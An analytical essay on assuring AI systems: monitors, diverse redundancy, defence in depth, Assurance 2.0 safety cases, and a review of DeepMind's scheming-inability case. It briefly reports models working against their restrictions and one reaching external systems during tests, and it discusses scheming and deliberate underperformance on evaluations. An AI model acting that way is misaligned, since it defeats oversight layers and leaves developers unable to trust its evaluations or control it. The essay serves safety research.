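*Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025) describes three kinds of monitors for guarding language models. Some filter out forbidden words or patterns, some enforce safety rules for a particular field, and some try to predict unsafe output before it appears. A word filter is easy to verify but misses harm in innocent-looking language. A predictive monitor could catch more, but it has to be far more complex, which removes the simplicity that made a guard attractive.

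A guard also enforces only the rules written for it, so it will let through any danger that the hazard analysis missed. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), which reviews ways to validate AI agents, finds that most papers on monitoring describe local safeguards without connecting them to requirements, simulation and evidence that an auditor could use. It concludes that runtime checks are necessary but cannot replace the rest of the process.

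### Diverse duplicates and defence in depth

Where no simple check exists, engineers can develop a second version of a component independently and compare the results. Suppose each version fails on one demand in 1,000. If the failures were independent, both versions would fail together on one demand in a million. But if the second version also fails on a tenth of the demands where the first fails, they fail together on one demand in 10,000, 100 times as often.

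Versions tend to share failures because some inputs are difficult for any design and because separate teams make similar assumptions. In *Mitigating potential deviations*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov say that how much a diverse design helps depends mainly on how correlated the failures are. They cite the 2003 North American blackout, in which backup systems failed the same way as the primary systems because they were not diverse.

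Bloomfield and Rushby expect diversity to make a system significantly safer but add less to confidence, because engineers find it very hard to show how much it helps in a particular case. Two language models could be an especially weak pair, since even rival companies train on much of the same public text and their models may therefore make the same mistakes.

Guards and duplicates can both serve as layers in defence in depth. British engineers used this approach in the early 1990s to settle a dispute about confidence in software at the Sizewell B nuclear power station. As Bishop and colleagues recount, the station's main protection system ran on software that was originally required to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. But the station also had a simpler secondary hardware system, and a review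 of the whole plant found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be acceptable for the software. Regulators licensed the reactor on the revised figure, and realistic testing later supported it with high confidence.

The dispute left open how sure a regulator should be. British law already used the principle that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable. Members of an official study group on safety computers suggested a companion principle, "as confident as reasonably practicable". Nobody had adopted it when Bishop and colleagues wrote, although the nuclear regulator's 2006 principles required independent work to build confidence in a safety system.

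### Safe use of AI or safe AI

In their October 2025 position paper, Bloomfield and Rushby turn the architectural advice into a general policy. They contrast "safe AI", the attempt to make the model itself trustworthy, with "safe use of AI", in which engineers assume the model may fail and design the rest of the system to handle its failures. They call aligning opaque models an "intractable problem" and urge engineers to stop attempting it.

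Bloomfield and Rushby's policy is most convincing where AI does one job inside a largely conventional system, such as perception in a self-driving car, and least convincing for general-purpose assistants and agents. They concede much of the difficulty with assistants and agents, whose correct outputs are hard to specify or check for ("I know it when I see it"). Traditional software can check some solutions that only AI can produce, and engineers can probe for bias by running several copies of a system on slightly different inputs. In other cases, the checker will probably be another AI.

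Bloomfield and Rushby want such checkers to differ from the systems they monitor and to be demonstrably more reliable. But showing that a checker is more reliable would again require evidence about an opaque model, which raises the same testing problem. The problem may be easier to solve for the checker because its task is narrower. Engineers can define its errors more precisely and, if other layers back it up, accept a higher failure rate, as the regulators did at Sizewell B.

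The word "intractable" is stronger than Bloomfield and Rushby's argument supports. They reason that training is bound to leave some harmful output because a model has so many defects and each is so rare. This is a good reason to doubt that alignment can ever be complete, but training could still make misbehaviour much rarer.

Developers would struggle to show how much rarer alignment makes misbehavior, since even a perfect test score supports only a limited claim. If a model passed 1,000 realistic scenarios without misbehaving, its developer could rule out a failure rate above about 0.3% with 95% confidence, but only for scenarios of that kind. Bloomfield and Rushby are right that nobody should rely on alignment alone in a critical system, but this does not justify abandoning it. Elsewhere in the paper they call internal tuning "welcome and necessary" though insufficient, which is easier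 to defend than their advice to stop pursuing alignment.

Alignment also affects how well the other layers work. A model that works against its restrictions, as OpenAI's models did in the 2026 tests, can defeat several layers for the same reason, so the layers' failures are no longer close to independent. If training makes this behaviour rarer, every layer outside the model becomes more dependable.

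### What developers' frameworks now contain

In 2024 Bloomfield and Rushby wrote that none of the company or national frameworks they had examined mentioned topics such as guards, diversity and defence in depth. They found only weak forms of assurance, such as red-teaming, and remedies that adjusted the model, an approach they compared to a fox guarding the henhouse. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes three early company policies. All three included evaluations designed to bring out a model's full capabilities, and conditions for halting development if the protections were not good enough.

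The situation has changed, at least at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* draws on risk-management standards such as ISO 42001, an international standard for organisations that use or develop AI. It also covers some models that only OpenAI's staff use, because those models might circumvent oversight. OpenAI (2026) published the document in May to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. It kept an older policy, the Preparedness Framework, as the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

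OpenAI made a larger change after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal cyber tests. In August, the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and tightened its controls on isolation, network access and permissions, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

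On 28 September OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company wants developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any such run on their most advanced models. Ideally the documents would amount to safety cases, which it calls an "aspirational north star". It doubts they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because of the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability".

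卜 reports that the guidelines cover alignment training, isolation and live monitoring. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the training run pauses automatically. A colleague from another team looks for flaws in the safety argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. Several senior leaders then review the argument, and any one of them can veto the run. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* presented the company's safeguards, from research to public release, under the heading "Defense in depth across the model lifecycle".

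Bloomfield and Rushby's complaint that frameworks do not mention these topics is therefore out of date for OpenAI, but their complaint about confidence still applies. The detailed account of the guidelines includes deadlines, reviews and vetoes, but no target failure rate and no required level of confidence in the safety argument. A list of layers also does not establish how likely they are to fail together.

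Anthropic intends to check a representative sample of its training data and rewards against Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how the model should behave, and to describe the process in its risk reports. The review is meant to find serious inconsistencies that Claude itself can detect. This may find many errors with little effort, but an AI checker may share the blind spots of the models whose training it reviews. For diversity, Bloomfield and Rushby would want a second checker with a different origin.

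OpenAI's decision to begin with training may make its safety cases easier to write. A developer can describe the computers it trains a model on, and the network, staff and permissions around them, so it can carry out steps 1 to 5 much more fully for a training run than for a public release. The hardest part is estimating how likely the isolation is to fail against a model more capable than any the company has tested.

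## Making the case: Assurance 2.0, its trials and the paper's reception

The third failure Bloomfield and Rushby warn about is that a team may find the right hazards and collect good evidence but still leave everyone else unsure what the evidence supports. They expect an assurance case to tell the people who deploy a system why they can trust it and under what conditions.

Other industries have often managed this badly. Offshore safety cases run to between 400 and 800 pages, according to Hazards Forum's *Risk, regulation and innovation*, and very few of the workers they are meant to protect will read one. A case can also mislead the people who do read it. In 2006 the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod over Afghanistan. Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the review of the loss, recalls in *Zen and safety cases* that contractors had produced a lot of paperwork describing the aircraft as safe "when manifestly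 it was not". He blames a culture of "paper safety", whose faults included obscure language, too little input from operators and a prior assumption that the aircraft was safe.

Bloomfield and Rushby see a similar danger in AI, where they find the use of assurance cases "less sceptical than we would prefer". They think the main hazards are complacency and confirmation bias, the habit of noticing whatever supports one's existing belief. Their remedy is Assurance 2.0, which requires people who write a case to record their doubts and deal with them.

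### Building a case for one claim

A hypothetical example from Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, shows how the method works. Suppose criminals use an AI model for a new type of cyberattack. The developer claims that it can detect the attack and take the model offline within seven days. In Assurance 2.0, the developer may support this claim with only five kinds of argument step, or building blocks:

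- Concretion makes a vague claim precise. "We can react quickly" becomes "we can take the model offline within seven days".
- Decomposition splits a claim into parts. Monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within five days, and they take the model offline within one more.
- Substitution replaces a claim with another that supports it, such as a claim about past attacks in place of one about future attacks.
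- Calculation works out one figure from others, such as the most an attack could cost in seven days from the most it could cost in one.
- Evidence incorporation connects a claim to a test result, review or analysis.

Bloomfield and Rushby generally expect each step to be deductive: if the supporting claims are true, the claim above them must be true. The decomposition above does not yet pass this test. One, five and one add up to seven, but staff might wait a weekend between two of the stages. The developer therefore adds a side-claim that each stage begins as soon as the previous one ends. This makes the step deductive and gives a reviewer a specific claim to question.

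The evidence comes at the bottom of the argument. Suppose staff have practised the shutdown ten times and finished within a day each time. The measured claim is that they did so in the drills, and the useful claim is that they would finish within a day during a real attack. The developer needs a reason to infer the second from the first, such as an argument that the drills were realistic.

Assessors then ask how strongly the evidence supports the useful claim. One measure Bloomfield and Rushby recommend is log P(E|C)/P(E|not C), which compares how likely the evidence E would be if the claim C were true with how likely it would be if C were false.

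Invented figures show why this matters. If staff knew about the drills in advance, they might have a 90% chance of passing all ten if they can cope with a real attack, and a 60% chance if they can't. The ratio is 1.5 and its logarithm (to base 10) is 0.18. If the drills came without warning at night, the chances might be 90% and 10%, which gives a ratio of 9 and a logarithm of 0.95. An assessor who was 90% sure of the claim beforehand would be 93% sure after the announced drills and 99% sure after the surprise ones. Nearly all of the 93% comes from the assessor's earlier confidence rather than from the drills.

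### Doubts and opposing cases

A defeater is a recorded doubt about any part of the case. Barrett and colleagues give the example of evidence that staff will not follow the shutdown procedure under pressure. The developer has to investigate this doubt with further argument and evidence. Until someone refutes the doubt, the claim about the shutdown has no support, and neither does any claim that depends on it, up to the top of the case. If the doubt is right, the developer must change the system or the argument. The developer may also accept a doubt as a residual risk after assessing the risk. Refuted defeaters stay in the file so a later reviewer with the same worry can see how the team answered it.

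People can go further by writing a counter-case, which is an argument for the opposite conclusion. Here they might argue that the company would not shut the model down in time, because hospitals and banks had come to depend on it and executives would hesitate. Bloomfield and Rushby also want counter-cases to be used when people agree on the evidence but disagree about values, for example about who should bear a risk.

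The case is finished when it is "indefeasible", meaning that the assessors can't think of any credible new information that would change their judgement. This is a demanding standard, but it depends on the assessors' imagination, because a team won't record a defeater about a danger it has never considered.

### How much rigour a decision needs

Bloomfield and Rushby ask assessors to consider the criticality of the decision as well as that of the system. That means asking how much harm a wrong decision could do before anyone noticed, and whether anyone could then undo it. For example, a company might let 100 employees try a model for a week, or publish the model's weights. Publishing the weights needs a much stronger case, even though the model is the same, because the company can undo only the trial.

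Stronger cases are usually longer, which makes them harder to communicate. Bloomfield and Rushby want evaluators to write a short "sentencing statement" for users, explaining why the system is safe, where they may deploy it and how they should use it. They give no example of such a statement for an AI system, and no evidence that the public would understand one. Barrett and colleagues recommend showing confidence to executives in pictures instead of text where possible, which may help the people who decide on deployment but does little for the public.

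### Seven components at 99.3%

Barrett and colleagues tested whether the method could quantify confidence. In a programme run by Arcadia Impact, they expanded a published template for arguing that an AI system cannot give cybercriminals much help. The seven-day claim was part of their expanded version. It rests on seven components: the evidence for each of the three stages, a side-claim for each piece of evidence, and the side-claim that there is no delay between stages.

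They combined the components in two ways. The first adds up the doubts. If an assessor has confidence p in each component, the doubt about each is 1 − p, and the doubt about the whole is at most seven times as large. To reach 95% confidence overall:

1 − 7(1 − p) = 0.95, so p = 0.99286

The second way multiplies the seven confidences together:

p⁷ = 0.95, so p = 0.99270

Either way, the assessor needs about 99.3% confidence in every component. Barrett and colleagues expect this to be very hard to achieve, especially for judgements about future events. They also tried lower figures, with 60%, 90% and 80% confidence in the evidence on the three stages and some doubt about the side-claims. Multiplying the confidences gave only 20% overall, and adding the doubts gave a result below zero, which they rounded up to zero. A full safety case is much larger than this fragment, and if the doubts are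 added, one with 100 components would need 99.95% confidence in each.

They caution that their result applies to independent claims that must all be true. Several arguments for the same claim could raise confidence instead of lowering it. The sum of the doubts is a safe upper limit on overall doubt even when the claims are not independent, so independence matters less than this caution suggests. But the limit can be far too pessimistic. If all seven doubts came from a single cause, such as an underfunded security team, the components would fail together, and 95% confidence in each could be enough for 95% overall.

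The arithmetic also penalises thorough work, since every extra claim adds some doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby allow assessors to adjust the figures by hand, but Barrett and colleagues point out that this is subjective. They also report that Bloomfield and Rushby attach little significance to the absolute figures and recommend them mainly for comparing arguments and finding weak spots. Practitioners seem to share these reservations. In a study that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of the 19 safety-case practitioners interviewed viewed quantitative methods negatively, and only one viewed them positively.

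This weakens one of the 2024 paper's complaints. Bloomfield and Rushby object that AI evaluation lacks theories for assuring behaviour "with quantifiable confidence", but their own method does not reliably supply a figure either. It is more useful for exposing weak steps. For example, the developer in the cyber case planned to watch for new types of attack after release because nobody could test for them beforehand. If anyone doubts that the monitoring will work, Assurance 2.0 calls for an assessment of the resulting risk. But nobody can estimate the damage from an unimagined attack, so the case can't be finished in the ordinary way. Barrett and colleagues suggest arguing instead that the wider system could recover.

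### The review of DeepMind's case

The second trial used a case that Google DeepMind published in 2025. DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model was unable to do severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. According to DeepMind, a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, or a basic understanding of its own circumstances. Gemini had done poorly in tests of both.

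Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe an outside review of this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. A team of six spent about four person-months on the review, and Bloomfield is one of the paper's six credited writers. DeepMind had a limited role: it clarified the main claim before the project began and could comment on a draft near the end.

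The reviewers found that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so they had to choose their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident. DeepMind also gave no model of the system it was assessing. The reviewers drew one with eleven components, including the language model's memory, tools, monitors and human supervisors, and judged that DeepMind's tests covered only the language model itself. It was also unclear who would use the system, because "internal deployment" could have meant DeepMind alone or the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees.

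They also doubted that severe harm requires exceptional stealth, because a single bad change can do enormous damage if it passes through a trusted channel. The CrowdStrike update of 2024 caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone, although nobody had hidden anything. In 2012 a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. The Knight Capital loss falls below the reviewers' own threshold, but the CrowdStrike case is enough to support their point.

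The test results supported a narrower conclusion than the one DeepMind drew. The reviewers found moderate support for the claims that Gemini lacked top-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks and did not reliably show the kinds of awareness the tests measured. They found only weak support for the claims that matter for deployment, that Gemini lacked these abilities in real use. Nine of the eleven awareness tests were variations on one problem, so they provided much less evidence than nine independent tests would have. DeepMind had also not ruled out that the model did badly on purpose.

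The reviewers wrote three counter-cases. In one they challenged the use of test results, and in another the reliance on human oversight. DeepMind had described that oversight only in outline, and it can weaken when people are tired, rushed or too trusting. In the third, they argued that tests of a product are not enough without evidence about the organisation behind it. If a company does not control changes to its model, for instance, results for one version are weak evidence about the next. The reviewers also noted that DeepMind expected its case to hold for a while, even though the case relies on the model lacking certain abilities, some of which developers want to improve because they make a model more useful.

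It is hard to tell how much of this came from Assurance 2.0. The team had studied the method a week before their first reading, and many of the problems were already evident at that reading. Nobody compared their work with that of a team using a different method. Two members weighed the evidence with the numerical measures described above. They found the exercise valuable as a discipline, but the outputs were "not directly useful". They reported verbal grades instead of numbers because the probabilities were too subjective and many of the tests overlapped.

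The verdict on DeepMind's safety case also depends on its purpose. The reviewers could not establish whether it had informed the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 or was only exploratory research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, and by that standard it had important gaps. It looks better as research, and the reviewers praised its clear argument and thoughtful tests. The case should have made its purpose clear, because readers should be able to tell which decision a safety case supports.

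### Who has used the argument

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues cite the 2024 paper for one point, in an appendix. They use it in the counter-case about test results, together with Bloomfield and Rushby's longer report, to argue that black-box testing alone can't establish the very low failure rates that dangerous systems need. They take their review method from other publications on Assurance 2.0. The citation is not independent, because Bloomfield co-wrote both papers.

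The 2025 cyber study is better evidence of outside interest in the method. Its six authors, who did not include Bloomfield or Rushby, chose Assurance 2.0 after considering alternatives. However, its lead author, Stephen Barrett, later led the DeepMind review, in which Bloomfield took part, so the two trials come from overlapping groups. Both are also about Assurance 2.0 more than the 2024 paper's wider argument about risks and system boundaries. Long's objection, that safety engineering runs into unsolved questions about agents, challenges that wider argument but concerns safety cases for advanced AI in general.

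Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), researchers at the University of York, make a similar criticism in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They cite the 2025 cyber study, but none of their 85 references is to Bloomfield and Rushby. They argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without many of the methods that made safety cases useful. If those methods do not carry over, they add, the success of safety cases in other industries is no reason to use them for AI.

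Feakins and colleagues mainly complain that AI researchers start their safety cases too late. In established industries, engineers begin a safety case when development starts and maintain it until the system is retired. AI researchers mostly write theirs when a model is ready for release, and argue that it is safe because tests have found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aviation, where an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". OpenAI's 2026 training guidelines partly address this complaint, since they call for a safety argument before a major training run continues.

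Feakins and colleagues also criticise the template behind the cyber study, because it gives evidence but no argument for the claim that a system poses no risk of new types of cyberattack. Barrett and colleagues expanded this part with arguments, side-claims and defeaters. The York team and Bloomfield and Rushby thus agree that a case needs explicit reasoning and hazard analysis, but the York team is more concerned with when developers build it, and Bloomfield and Rushby with how hard anyone tries to defeat it.

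### Safety cases or risk reports

Some AI safety researchers would rather have companies write risk reports than safety cases. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) proposes a public report that gathers the evidence on a company's current and near-future catastrophic risks and discusses the biggest problems with how the company handles them. He worries that people who set out to argue that a model is safe will reason one-sidedly. He expects an emphasis on safety cases to produce bad ones and to make employees less likely to look for evidence of danger. He also doubts that a poor safety case would prompt strong action.

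Joshua Clymer, who co-wrote an influential 2024 paper on safety cases for AI, also prefers risk reports for now. He thinks writing a safety case helps researchers think clearly, but publishing one takes more work than it is worth. He also thinks it is harder to win political support for safety cases, because they would restrict AI development more.

Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt is describing paper safety, a failing that safety engineers have debated for years. They say a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development. A similar debate followed the Nimrod inquiry. Haddon-Cave recalls that the inquiry recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", but Feakins and colleagues report that authorities including the UK Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected the idea.

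Defeaters and counter-cases answer part of Greenblatt's worry, because a team using them has to look for reasons its conclusion might be wrong. But DeepMind's case shows that a team can write down doubts without resolving them. DeepMind had identified many of the defeaters itself, including the possibility that oversight of AI would be weaker than oversight of people. It still concluded that the case would hold in the near future, without estimating the remaining risks or explaining why they were acceptable. That case would be unfinished under the strict rules of Assurance 2.0, though the rules only matter if someone outside the team can enforce them.

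The objection about effort is partly a matter of scale. Four person-months is little for a company that trains leading AI models, but it covered only one round of reviewing one published argument, and the reviewers had none of the hazard logs or risk targets that they thought should come with it. Producing those documents would take far more work. Risk reports are also long, and a company can overlook a hazard in either format. Anthropic's first report ran to 104 pages, according to the commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which nevertheless found some risks missing and proposed a section to explain such omissions.

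The two documents can also be combined. Greenblatt accepts that developers should plausibly try to write a safety case and have it criticised inside the risk report, and that they should admit when they can no longer argue convincingly for a high degree of safety. A safety case with its defeaters and a counter-case attached would contain much of what he wants. The main remaining difference arises when the evidence is poor. A company can complete an honest risk report by stating that its model may be dangerous, and then release the model anyway. A rule requiring a safety case before release would stop the company, because it can't complete a safety case by making that admission.
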